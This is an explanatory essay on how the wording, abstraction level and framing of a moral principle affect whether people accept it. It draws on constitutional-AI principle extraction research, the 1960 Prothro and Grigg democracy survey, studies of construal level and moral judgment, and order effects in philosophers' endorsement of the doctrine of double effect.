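# How the wording and framing of a moral principle affect whether people accept it

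## How a principle drawn from a person's judgments gets its wording

A moral principle is a general statement about how people ought to act, such as "keep your promises". People usually judge particular cases first and put a principle into words only afterwards, if at all. Philosophers have long looked for rules that would account for people's judgments about cases, and language models can now do this for anyone with little effort. An *induced principle* is a moral principle inferred from such judgments. The *extracting model* is the language model that infers and words it, and the *presenter* is whoever shows it to the person, such as a researcher, an adviser or a chatbot. The person then agrees or declines. *Acceptance* is recorded agreement, whatever caused it.

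Many sentences can fit the same moral judgments, and people respond to them differently. Whether a person accepts one can depend on how abstract it is, how much approval or disapproval its words carry, whether the presenter describes it as something the person already believes, and how authoritative the presenter seems. Whoever picks the wording therefore has some influence over whether the person accepts the principle.

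### From choices to sentences

Most of the technical work on this problem concerns judgments about a chatbot's answers, which are simpler than moral judgments but have the same structure. Developers collect large numbers of these judgments by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. In a training method called constitutional AI, a model makes such judgments by following a written list of principles, its "constitution". *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with people's judgments and derives a constitution from them. The aim is to find the list of at most *n* principles that, when a language model follows it, makes the model's choices match people's as often as possible.

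The procedure first gives a language model one pair of answers and the person's choice between them, and the model writes several short rules that might explain the choice. An embedding model then turns each rule into a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings lie close together, and a clustering algorithm groups them. The program keeps one rule at random from each cluster. A language model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs and votes for the first answer, for the second, or for "not relevant". The program discards rules that produce more incorrect votes than correct ones and rules that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

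Nobody in this process asks the people who made the choices whether they would accept the result. The wording comes from the proposal and the random draw, and the test removes a phrasing only if it produces the wrong votes. The wording can therefore vary a good deal, as it did in a trial where Findeis and colleagues built the data from their own rules. One rule was to select lemon over raspberry ice cream. They ran the procedure six times and printed the best, median and worst of the resulting constitutions. In the best, the model was to prefer the answer that "emphasizes specific flavor (Lemon Ice Cream)". In the median, it was to prefer the answer that "offers a citrus flavor option", and in the worst, the answer that "suggests a tangy treat for refreshment". All three recognizably describe a preference for lemon, but a citrus option could also be lime, and a tangy treat could be raspberry.

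The tone of the wording also varies. On a set of real human choices, the best-fitting constitution contained a rule favoring "detailed information and context" and another favoring "redundant information". These plausibly describe much the same taste for longer answers, one favorably and the other unfavorably, and an annotator would probably admit more readily to the first. Some of the unfavorable tone comes from the instructions, since one of the two prompts presented the choices as a search for bad answers. Findeis and colleagues doubt that the annotators consciously favored redundancy. More generally, they don't claim that a rule reproducing someone's choices helped produce them.

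### Why the judgments do not settle it

One remedy is to ask people for their reasons. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) did this at Duke University in *Beyond Preferences*, using a pipeline called Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI). It starts with annotators' written reasons for preferring one answer over another. A model rewrites each reason as a general principle, and an algorithm clusters the principles. A model then writes a new sentence summarizing the five principles nearest each cluster's center, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI picks one rule from each cluster at random. GCAI scores these summaries by how well they predict the annotators' choices. A second stream starts from what people said they wanted from AI in general, before they had talked to any particular system. These statements aren't tied to choices, so the pipeline ranks their clusters by how close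 together their members are. Half of the final principles come from each stream.

Bell and colleagues use two replies to a nonsense message to show why annotators' reasons are needed. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply apologizes for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, longer reply offers help, names the two words it cannot interpret and asks for context. The annotator preferred the longer reply, writing that the shorter one came across as a little snarky and that its request for English seemed dismissive. The principle behind the choice concerned tone, not length, but an extracting model given only the choice might well infer that replies should be complete and detailed.

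"Be detailed" and "do not be dismissive" both fit the flurk choice. Separating them would require another case, such as a choice between a short warm reply and a long curt one. Bell and colleagues describe principles as "underdetermined by preference annotations". Written reasons rule out some principles but can leave more than one. This annotator praised a considerate question and an openness to playful requests, but a principle about consideration and one about playfulness would lead to different judgments of a considerate refusal to play along. Bell and colleagues accept that several constitutions may still explain the same data equally well.

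Rewriting a person's statement as a principle can broaden its meaning. One person, answering a survey question about which principles AI should follow, wrote "Do not show me any vile or unethical responses." The extracting model turned this into "AI should not provide vile or unethical responses." This kept the word "vile" but changed a request about what one person wants to see into a rule about what AI should provide to anyone. The person may have meant the broader rule, since the question was about AI in general, but did not state it. For reasons like this, Bell and colleagues treat the pipeline's output as candidate principles that the people concerned should discuss and ratify. They point out that the pipeline's scores rank sentences those people have never seen.

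Other methods get more out of each judgment. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes. In one experiment, the topic was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. They give the example of a reader who likes articles about tennis, and who may follow the professional circuit or may only want a better serve. A few examples of articles would not show which, but a question might. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) instead stage a debate among personas to collect several competing rationales for each choice. This is useful if the first guess was too simple, but it adds no new testimony from the person who chose.

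### The same sentence, read differently

Even when a principle's wording is fixed, what it implies may depend on the reader. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same principles and the same pairs of answers, and recorded which answer each model took each principle to favor. When two different models both classified a principle as applicable, they picked the same answer 72.2% of the time for principles from the ordinary procedure and 73.0% after a refinement meant to make the principles less vague. Random picks would agree 50% of the time. Repeated runs of a single model agreed 80.5% of the time.

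So a principle's text leaves a good deal open to interpretation, though most of the shortfall from perfect agreement appears within one model, and switching to a different model adds about eight points. Some of that increase reflects weak models. DeepSeek v3.1 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another 78 to 80% of the time on the ordinary principles, while all pairs that included the small GPT-5.4-nano agreed 65 to 67% of the time. Better models may well close part of the gap. These principles concerned the quality of a chatbot's answers, and the readers were models, so the figures do not transfer directly to people reading moral sentences. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect "harm" or "important" to be read more uniformly than "concise".

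The extracted principles also depend on which model extracts them. Clifford and colleagues compared the constitutions that DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o-mini derived from the same dataset. A model following the DeepSeek constitution reproduced 65.7% of the choices held back for testing, and a model following the GPT-4o-mini constitution reproduced nearly the same share, 66.0%. Yet the DeepSeek list leaned towards understanding the user's concern and the context of relationships, while the GPT-4o-mini list leaned towards inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice, such as on cash flow. Someone who made those choices could have been shown either list as an account of their own values, depending on which model the presenter used.

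### A worked example: telling the truth

Suppose a woman named Ruth judges that it is wrong to hide a diagnosis from a patient who asks about it and wrong to deny a partner's affair to a friend who asks, but fine to keep a surprise party secret and fine not to volunteer an opinion of somebody's haircut. A model that extracts principles from judgments has to turn these four into a principle. Here are five sentences it could write, with what each implies for a case Ruth has not judged, in which a man with dementia whose wife is dead keeps asking his carer where she is.

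| Wording | Sentence | What it implies for the carer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | If a patient asks about a diagnosis, or a friend asks about a partner's affair, tell them the truth. | Nothing; the case lies outside it |
| Abstract | If someone asks about something important in their own life, tell them the truth. | Tell him that she is dead, every time he asks |
| Emotive | If someone asks about something important in their own life, it is a betrayal to keep the truth from them. | The same as the abstract wording, if "betrayal" just means a serious wrong |
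| Attributed | You believe that if someone asks about something important in their own life, you should tell them the truth. | The same as the abstract wording |
| Authoritative | Ethicists hold that if someone asks about something important in their own life, you should tell them the truth. | The same as the abstract wording |

All five fit Ruth's four judgments. The patient and the friend have asked about something that matters to them, and nobody has asked about the party or the haircut. But other abstract sentences fit just as well, such as "If someone asks a question and could make use of the answer, tell them the truth." The patient can use the answer to plan a treatment and the friend can use it to leave the partner, while staying silent about the party and the haircut is still allowed because nobody asked. The man with dementia will soon forget the answer and can't use it, so under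 this principle the carer has no duty to tell him. Ruth's four judgments fit both principles, so they can't be used to choose between them, just as the flurk choice couldn't be used to choose between detail and tone.

A principle fits Ruth's judgments if it requires the truth in the diagnosis and affair cases but not in the party and haircut cases. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to sort ten further cases into those that require the truth and those that don't, all consistent with her judgments. Most would make absurd principles that a good extracting model would never produce, but the standard for a reasonable principle would come from the model rather than from Ruth.

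A change of wording from *P* to *P*′ is a *verdict-preserving change* if *D*(*P*) = *D*(*P*′), that is, if both wordings imply the same thing for every case. Agreement on the four cases that Ruth has judged is a much weaker condition, but it is all that the extracting model can check against her answers.

*Attribution*, which means presenting the principle as something the person already holds, is normally verdict-preserving. "You believe that" adds a separate claim about Ruth's mind, and "Ethicists hold that" adds one about a profession, but neither changes the principle itself. Ruth might consistently reply that she has never believed the principle but that it sounds right. Some wordings are exceptions, such as "As a nurse, you believe...", which may confine the principle to nurses.

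Ruth is not necessarily making a mistake if those added words move her. If ethicists really held the principle, and Ruth thought they had considered more cases than she had, their view would give her some reason for confidence in it. (The claim in the table is made up, so here it would give her none.) Attribution is harder to defend this way, because a presenter who has seen four of Ruth's judgments is poorly placed to tell her what she believes. Either way, the preamble does not change her commitments about cases.

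Changing a principle's *abstraction level*, meaning how far its wording leaves out the circumstances in which it applies, usually changes what it commits a person to. When Ruth moves from the narrow sentence to the abstract one, her view about diagnoses and affairs becomes a view about every important question anyone might ask about their own life, including the case of the dead wife. Abstraction is occasionally harmless, as with "if your mother or your father asks" and "if a parent asks", which cover the same people. But an abstract principle is usually meant to reach cases that the narrower one did not, so a person can accept the narrower one and reject the abstract one without contradicting herself.

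*Emotive vocabulary*, words that carry approval or disapproval as well as a description, can change which cases a principle covers, but doesn't always. If Ruth takes "betrayal" as a strong word for a wrong, the emotive sentence covers exactly the same cases as the abstract one but expresses stronger disapproval. But she may think that betrayal requires disloyalty. A carer who says gently that the man's wife is out is hardly being disloyal to him, so on that reading the sentence no longer covers the gentle answer. A presenter who chose the word for its force may not notice that it has also changed the principle. The figures from Clifford and colleagues matter here because whether a rewording preserves the verdicts depends on how readers apply it. If one reader applies even an unchanged sentence differently from one occasion to the next, a small shift after a rewording proves little.

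### Two kinds of framing

Psychologists and political scientists study related effects, which they call framing, mostly in descriptions of facts and options. Druckman (2001) lists several meanings of the word, from a decision-maker's conception of the options to a "central organizing idea or story line" that gives events their meaning. Two kinds of framing are enough here. *Equivalence framing* describes the same facts or options in logically equivalent words. *Emphasis framing* describes a matter so that some considerations stand out over others.

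The best-known equivalence frame is the disease problem that Tversky and Kahneman gave to students in a classroom, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). The United States is preparing for a disease that experts expect to kill 600 people, and the students must choose between two programs. One group of 152 read that program A would save 200 people, and that program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under program C, and that program D had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose C, even though C and D are the same programs as A and B, described by deaths instead of survivors. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

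They explain this by proposing that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life adds less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain then feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, so people choose the sure option. Losing 400 for certain feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600, so people gamble. The wording matters because it sets the reference point. The descriptions may not be strictly equivalent, since program A mentions only the 200 who live and readers have to infer that the other 400 die. Most readers presumably do, but equivalence, like verdict preservation, still depends on what readers take the words to mean.

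The chapter *Equivalence and emphasis frames* counts changes of unit as equivalence frames, so these frames need not involve gains and losses. For example, 100 families losing their homes each day is the same fact as 36,500 losing them in a year. A principle can also have equivalent wordings, and swapping one for another always preserves its verdicts. But wordings that preserve the verdicts are not always logically equivalent. Adding "Ethicists hold that" to a principle keeps its verdicts the same but adds a claim about ethicists.

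Emphasis framing matters more in how a presenter describes the cases. A presenter can truthfully say that the man with dementia is asking a sincere question about his own wife, or that he grieves as if for the first time whenever someone answers it. The first description will probably move a listener towards honesty, and the second towards kindness. Ruth's original judgments were subject to framing too. She said that it was wrong to "hide" a diagnosis and to "deny" an affair. If someone had asked her about sparing a frightened patient bad news, she might have given a different answer, and the extracting model would have started from different data.

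### What a yes records

When Ruth says yes to one of the five sentences, she shows that she agreed to that sentence, from that presenter, on that occasion. This is already more than Inverse Constitutional AI or GCAI obtains, since both select principles without anyone first being asked about the finished versions. Her yes does not show that the principle guided her four judgments, or that she would prefer it to the rival principle about answers people can use, which she has not seen. If the sentence began "Ethicists hold that", she may have been deferring to ethicists rather than agreeing with the principle.

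Accepting a principle also doesn't guarantee that it will predict a person's judgments. Suppose Ruth accepts the abstract wording but, when asked about the carer, says that of course he should tell the man that his wife is out. She may never have thought about such a case, and may now want to withdraw her acceptance. She may have taken "someone" to mean someone who can remember the answer, and so accepted a different principle from the one the presenter meant. Or she may hold the principle as a rule of thumb that allows exceptions. The presenter can find out which explanation is right only by asking her more questions, about the carer and about the rival wording. Li and colleagues used the first kind of question in their test. They gave people new scenarios and checked whether the model had predicted their answers, rather than asking them to endorse a summary of their views on stealing bread.

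## Abstract and specific wording: a 1960 survey on democracy and a 2026 survey on AI principles

In the 1950s many political theorists held that a democracy can last only if its citizens agree on fundamentals. They rarely said which fundamentals, or how much agreement was needed. James Prothro and Charles Grigg suspected that Americans agreed on less than the theorists assumed. For *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (Prothro and Grigg, 1960), they asked voters about the principles of democracy, both in general terms and as statements about particular people and elections.

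### Fifteen statements about democracy

Prothro and Grigg randomly sampled one percent of the registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They chose people likely to agree on democracy, since residents of these towns were unusually well educated and registered voters take at least some part in politics. Interviewers presented five general statements: that democracy is the best form of government, that voters should choose officials by majority, that "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy," that the minority should be free to criticize majority decisions, and that people in the minority should be free to try to win majority support. Agreement ranged from 94.7% to 98.0%, with no important differences by town, education, income, age, sex or party.

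The interviewers also presented ten specific statements. Prothro and Grigg worked out from the general principles which answer to each was the democratic one.

| Specific statement | Democratic answer | Majority in Ann Arbor | Majority in Tallahassee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on tax-funded projects | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
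| White people should keep a legally elected Black mayor from taking office | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
| People should keep a legally elected Communist mayor from taking office | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| A medical association may get doctors to vote as a bloc | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| A person may give a speech against churches and religion | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| A person may give a speech for government ownership of railroads and big industries | Agree | Agree | Agree |
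| An admitted Communist may give a speech for Communism | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| A Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
| A Communist should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | Agree | Agree |

Agreement did not reach 90% in either town on any of the ten statements. Prothro and Grigg treated any result between 25% and 75% as closer to an even split than to consensus. Six statements fell in that range in both towns, and the two about Black candidates did so only in Tallahassee. The taxpayer statement fell outside the range only because so many people gave the undemocratic answer. Highly educated voters gave the most democratic answers to every statement, but 75.8% of them in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee still wanted only taxpayers to vote on tax-funded projects.

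Anyone who accepts a principle without exceptions, and is consistent, must accept what it implies in every case it covers. So the share of people who accept a principle should never be larger than the share who accept its least popular application. In Tallahassee, 42.0% said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. If about 95% of the same voters agreed that people in the minority should be free to try to win majority support, at least 37% of them (42 + 95 − 100) gave both answers.

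Those people contradicted themselves only if the general principles they accepted imply the specific answers they rejected. Prothro and Grigg defended the taxpayer item with a syllogism. Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, people who pay no tax are citizens, and so they should have a vote on tax-funded projects. That argument is valid if the first premise has no exceptions. Some of the other derivations are weaker. A voter could object to doctors voting as a bloc because a bloc gives them more than an equal chance to influence policy. Some respondents may have taken "people in the minority" to mean whoever lost the last vote rather than a racial minority. And a voter who believed that Communists in power would abolish elections might have barred them from office to protect majority rule.

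The format of the questions may also have widened the gap. The democratic answer was "agree" for all five general statements but "disagree" for six of the ten specific ones. A person who tends to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would look democratic on the general statements and undemocratic on those six. This can't be the whole explanation, because "agree" was also the democratic answer to the statements on bloc voting, anti-religious speech and Communist speech, and all three divided respondents in both towns.

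Prothro and Grigg thought that education mattered because educated people better understood what the broad principles logically imply. Other political scientists conjectured that agreement was greater among the politically active. The survey and a similar one by Herbert McClosky contributed to the pluralist orthodoxy in American political science at the time. In *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, Femia (1979) argued that both were unsound in theory and in evidence. Prothro and Grigg were wary of using the specific answers to predict how people would act. For example, a few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned actively for mayor of Tallahassee, and white residents made no effort to stop him.

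### The jazz singers

General wording won agreement in the democracy survey, but it doesn't always. Many political philosophers hold that people cannot deserve what they owe to luck, and John Rawls counted this idea among "the fixed points of our considered judgments". In *Is Desert in the Details?* (2010), Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols tested whether other people share it.

Giberson's *Fairness Reasoning in the Abstract and the Concrete* reproduces two questions from a study of fairness. One group imagined that some people earn more than others solely because of genetic advantages, and said whether this was fair. Another group read about Amy and Beth, who both want to be professional jazz singers and practice equally hard. Beth was born with the better voice, so she draws bigger audiences and earns more. People who read the general question said the extra income was unfair, while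 people who read about Beth said hers was fair.

Here fewer people agreed with the general claim than with the specific one. If the researchers had asked whether it is *unfair* to earn more through genetic luck, more people would presumably have agreed with the general claim than with the same claim about Beth. So abstract wording can raise or lower acceptance, depending on which of two opposed principles the presenter states in general terms.

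Giberson suggests that the general question pairs a reward directly with a random advantage, which can't merit anything. The story adds a good performance, which can merit a reward. He predicted that people who had approved of Beth's income would be much less approving if the researchers then asked them the general question.

He also regards the added details as morally neutral. This is harder to accept, because Beth works hard and her listeners choose to come. Someone reading the general question might instead have pictured a man whose boss pays him more for being tall. If so, the two groups were judging different situations, and neither was inconsistent.

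Professional training does not remove the effect. According to *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox* (2020), people often support punishing a misdeed when it is described concretely but not when it is described abstractly. In its experiments, both professional judges and laypeople sometimes reached opposite conclusions about an issue depending on how abstractly it was worded.

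### Why the answers come apart

One explanation is that people attach unstated exceptions to general statements. Someone who agrees that people should keep their promises doesn't usually mean that a parent should keep a lunch appointment when their child needs to go to the hospital. The taxpayer item fits this explanation best. It involves no hated group and little drama, and a respondent may well have believed that citizens should have equal influence except over how other people's money is spent. Adding "with no exceptions" to the general statement would test this. If agreement fell sharply, many of the people who agreed with the original statement had exceptions in mind.

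Readers may also supply their own examples. "The minority" might make one person think of a few dissenters on a school board and another think of a Communist speaking in public. Both can agree with a statement about "the minority" but agree on few specific cases. A respondent could also agree with the statement and then be surprised by the example the researcher had in mind. Asking respondents what they pictured would help researchers detect these differences, although some people probably picture nothing specific.

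Emotion is another factor. More than three quarters of voters in each town Prothro and Grigg surveyed would have allowed a speech in favor of government ownership of industry, but a speech by an admitted Communist divided both towns. Communism includes government ownership of industry but also much more, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, the speaker's label very likely explains some of the difference. Prothro and Grigg inferred that people who would silence the Communist were expressing a dislike of Communists rather than of free speech.

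Emotion can't explain the taxpayer item, and unstated exceptions don't explain much about Beth, since the general question about genetic advantage already included the word "solely". Probably more than one of these mechanisms is involved, and their relative importance varies with the subject. They also imply different things about the person. If Ruth agrees that people should hear the truth about important matters but recoils from the case of the man with dementia, her distress might be distracting her from a principle she holds, or it might equally have made her notice a consideration that the principle leaves out.

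### Twenty principles for a chatbot

Bell and colleagues found very high agreement with general principles when they tested GCAI, their pipeline for drawing principles from people's stated reasons and values. They compared its list of ten principles with ten from Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), which uses only people's choices. They recruited 101 American adults through the survey platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of two tasks.

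Fifty people each rated six principles, three from each list, one at a time on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Personal agreement averaged 4.57 for the ICAI principles and 4.44 for the GCAI ones, a difference within the margin of error. Agreement that the principles would be suitable for governing AI averaged 4.44 and 4.39, respectively. The principle with the lowest personal agreement, about representing "the unique qualities of subjects", averaged 4.07.

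The other 51 people read both lists in full and said which they preferred. For personal use, 41 chose the GCAI list and 10 the ICAI list. For governing AI across the United States, the split was 40 to 10, with one person neutral. On moral grounding, it was 43 to 2, and six people saw no difference.

Part of the contrast is a *ceiling effect*, in which most answers are so near the top of a scale that they have little room to differ. If everyone had answered either 4 or 5, averages of 4.57 and 4.44 would mean that 57% of the ratings for one list were fives and 44% for the other. A respondent who mildly likes one principle and considers another indispensable may well give both a 5. A forced comparison has no such ceiling, so even a slight preference counts.

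The ceiling does not explain why the ICAI principles came out slightly ahead when people rated them singly, but what the list leaves out may. All ten principles concern the form and helpfulness of an answer, and none mentions truth, harm or bias. Someone rating "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" alone has no reason to mark it down for failing to prohibit lies, and would notice the omission only on seeing the other list.

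People's written reasons support this reading. Factual accuracy was the most common theme, appearing in 19 of the 51 explanations of personal preference. Yet when people rated the principles one at a time, "Consistently offer factual and accurate information" ranked tenth of the twenty in overall score. Each of the 51 people explained two preferences. All 70 explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favored the GCAI list. Those who preferred the ICAI list mostly expected it to produce more direct answers or found it easier to read. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts and stress how its principles work together. Omission seems a simpler explanation, since a list can lack something important even if its principles don't interact.

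The difference affected how models behaved. Bell and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, Mistral-7B, one on each list, and gave both 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They coded 37% of the answers from the model trained on the ICAI list as containing harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% for the other model, a gap that the single ratings did not indicate.

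The survey doesn't isolate the effect of abstract wording, because the lists differ in content as well as wording, both are abstract, and it included no specific statements like Prothro and Grigg's. The GCAI list requires a chatbot to be factual and accurate and also to be "friendly, kind, and respectful". Nearly everyone would accept both requirements, but they could disagree sharply about what the chatbot should tell a man who has just shared a bad poem about his late mother. When Bell and colleagues asked which list was freer of contradictions, without giving people cases like this one, 25 chose the GCAI list, 9 the ICAI list, and 16 neither.

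### Distance and harsh judgment

Thinking abstractly may lead people to give moral principles more weight. If so, abstract wording could strengthen a person's commitment to a principle as well as make them more likely to agree with it. Tal Eyal, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope reported evidence for something like this in 2008. They relied on construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant things in terms of a few essential features and about near things in detail. They took moral principles to be essential features and extenuating circumstances to be details, so they expected people to judge distant wrongs more harshly than near ones.

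Participants read about acts such as a brother and sister having sex once, with contraception. Some imagined the acts happening the next day and others the next year. As the theory predicted, people judged the acts more harshly when they were a year away. They were also harsher when judging from another person's point of view rather than their own. Good deeds with a selfish side, such as a fashion company's donation that also raised its sales, seemed more virtuous at a distance.

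Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, tried to extend this and got the opposite result. They changed how people were thinking beforehand instead of the distance of the events. They had 34 students at Northwestern University write a chain of answers about either *why* or *how* they would look after their health. The "why" questions were meant to induce abstract thinking, and the "how" questions concrete thinking. The students then judged several transgressions, including the incest story. On a scale where 5 was the harshest judgment, the "how" group averaged 3.67 and the "why" group 2.55. Concrete thinking also led to harsher judgments of ordinary student misconduct and more praise for good deeds.

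Gong and Medin then repeated the experiment about tomorrow and next year with 36 students. They report harsher judgments for tomorrow, again contradicting Eyal and her colleagues. Their printed averages show the opposite, but a later analysis that included their data supports their description, so they probably swapped two labels. They suggest that concrete thinking makes an act more vivid, and cite research showing that the Nuremberg prosecutors favored very concrete descriptions of the defendants' acts. They also wonder whether American students heard the extenuating details as poor excuses.

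Žeželj and Jokić (2014) tried to settle the matter in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*. They ran four preregistered experiments using the original stories, then pooled their results with the earlier laboratories' data.

| What the experimenters varied | Students in Belgrade | Result in Belgrade | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong act tomorrow or next year | 116 | No difference | No difference (210 people) |
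| Own or another person's viewpoint | 105 | Harsher from another's viewpoint | The same (145 people) |
| Good deed tomorrow or next year | 84 | No difference | No difference (131 people) |
| "How" or "why" questions beforehand | 48 | Harsher after "how" | The same (163 people) |

So one manipulation supported Eyal and her colleagues, one supported Gong and Medin, and a delay of a year made no reliable difference. Eyal, Liberman and Trope replied in *Thinking of why a transgression occurred may draw attention to extenuating circumstances* (2014). As the title suggests, someone in the habit of asking "why?" may start looking for reasons that excuse the act. This is plausible, but it weakens the theory considerably. If abstract thinking sometimes directs attention to principles and sometimes to excuses, the theory can't predict which way a judgment will move unless we know what the abstract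 thoughts are about. Žeželj and Jokić then tested the proposed mechanism on good deeds in *A Rejoinder to Comments by Eyal, Liberman, & Trope and Gong & Medin* (2014) and called for researchers to re-evaluate these procedures.

A much larger project has since challenged the theory's basic premise that distance makes people think more abstractly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, measuring abstraction with a standard questionnaire on whether people describe actions by purpose or by method. Distance in time had raised abstraction by 0.92 standard deviations in the original experiment, but raised it by 0.08 in the new one. For distance in space, the effect fell from 0.55 to 0.04. Making an event less likely also had almost no effect. Social distance appeared to make people think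 *less* abstractly, but this effect disappeared once Calderon and colleagues allowed for how positive the answer options sounded.

Defenders of the theory dispute these results. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the project, criticizes it for inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations of distance, and reports a new replication in which distance in time did have an effect. Even if the commentary is right about time, this would show only that people describe distant actions more abstractly, and the moral results would be as mixed as before.

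The experiments on moral judgment in this dispute varied people's state of mind or the distance of the event, and measured how harshly they judged an act. None of the experiments reworded a principle, so they bear only indirectly on the wording of principles. But they remove one reason for expecting abstract wording to make people more principled.

### More agreeable, or less binding?

Taken literally, an abstract principle commits a person to more than a specific one does, because it covers more cases. But people may feel they are committing to less, because nobody has shown them a case where the principle conflicts with something they want, and they can keep whatever exceptions they like.

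Alternatively, people may sincerely accept general ideals because they find them attractive, but fail to live up to them in specific cases, such as when a Communist wants to give a speech. The results on education give this some support. Prothro and Grigg believed that educated voters were more consistent because they understood what the principles implied. If so, at least some people do apply a principle even in cases they dislike. But educated people may have been more tolerant for other reasons, and most of them still departed from the principle on the taxpayer item.

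Prothro and Grigg recorded people's answers about both the general principle and the specific case, but did not report asking anyone about the conflict between them. Replies to that question would help show what people had meant by agreeing to the principle. Someone who sincerely accepted that every citizen should have equal influence should feel some pressure to let the non-taxpayer vote, while someone who had accepted it only as a rough generalization would be more likely to say it was never meant for such cases.

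An experiment on abstraction alone would also have to keep the content fixed. Researchers could give one group the general sentence and another a full list of the cases it covers, then ask both groups for verdicts on every case. Much of the existing research varies something else. For instance, *Construal Level of Thought and the Perceived Norm Level* (Fujita and Taniguchi, 2025) measured how abstractly 118 students tended to think, and tested whether the more abstract thinkers judged misconduct by more abstract norms, such as legal ones. A survey in Lund, Sweden, used both general principles and concrete issues, but mainly to see whether people would notice that someone had altered their answers.

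On the evidence so far, the better explanation is that people accept abstract wording more readily because it commits them to less. Freiman and Nichols's general question drew less approval than the story about Beth, which is the opposite of what we would expect if abstraction were attractive in itself. The democracy survey also fits this explanation, since such large majorities could hardly have accepted the principles without exceptions and then rejected so many applications. The chatbot ratings add only that people will agree with almost any sensible general principle when they see it alone. The 94.7% to 98.0% of voters who agreed with Prothro and Grigg's general statements probably meant it, but they had not yet considered the specific cases about taxpayers, doctors and a Communist.

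## Cases shown before the principle: philosophers and the doctrine of double effect

People often read a moral principle just after thinking about particular cases, such as several in a survey or a problem of their own that they described to an adviser or a chatbot. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether those earlier cases affect acceptance of the principle. They gave everyone the same wording of the principle and changed only the order in which people judged the cases. Many participants were professional philosophers, who had presumably met the principle long before.

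### Switch, Push and the doctrine

The principle was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect. Versions of it go back at least to Thomas Aquinas, and philosophers now often discuss it using a pair of cases.

In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people. You can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path, so that his weight slows it down. Many people think it is fine to flip the switch, but most think it is wrong to push the man.

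The doctrine offers a reason for treating the cases differently. Pushing the man saves the five only because the boxcar hits him, whereas flipping the switch would save them just as well if the side track were empty. So people who judge the two cases differently have some reason to find the doctrine attractive, and people who judge them alike have some reason to doubt it. But people might also judge the cases differently because Push involves shoving somebody with your hands.

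### Two orders, one principle

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) recruited philosophers, academics in other fields and people without advanced degrees online. Participants rated each case on a seven-point scale from "extremely morally good" to "extremely morally bad". People who saw Push first usually condemned it and then rated Switch about as badly. People who saw Switch first usually accepted it but still condemned Push, and only about half rated the two alike. The order therefore mainly affected ratings of Switch. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) describes a more general version of this pattern, in which a judgment shifts only if people normally find the action acceptable and have just read about one they find unacceptable.

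At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether killing one person as a means of saving several was morally better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect of saving several. They counted "worse" as endorsing the doctrine of double effect. Demaree-Cotton (2014) lists the results by group in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*

| Respondents | Endorsed the doctrine after Switch first | Endorsed it after Push first |
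|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and expertise in ethics | 59% | 40% |
| Academics in other fields | 51% | 55% |
| People without advanced degrees | 46% | 53% |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman expected more people to endorse the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and more philosophers did. The gap for ethicists was slightly larger but not statistically significant, because there were fewer of them. Non-philosophers showed no such effect, and those without advanced degrees leaned slightly the other way. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, suspects that many non-philosophers did not connect the abstract question with cases they had judged much earlier. Philosophers did see the connection, so some chose the answer that fitted their ratings.

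The questionnaire also contained a pair of cases about moral luck, in which two people behave identically but only one causes harm. For example, one drunk driver gets home safely and another kills somebody. Putting the unlucky case first made people more likely to treat the two drivers differently. Among philosophers, 70% endorsed the doctrine of double effect when the order of both pairs favored drawing distinctions, compared with 28% when both orders favored treating the cases alike. For the ethicists, the figures were 62% and 29%.

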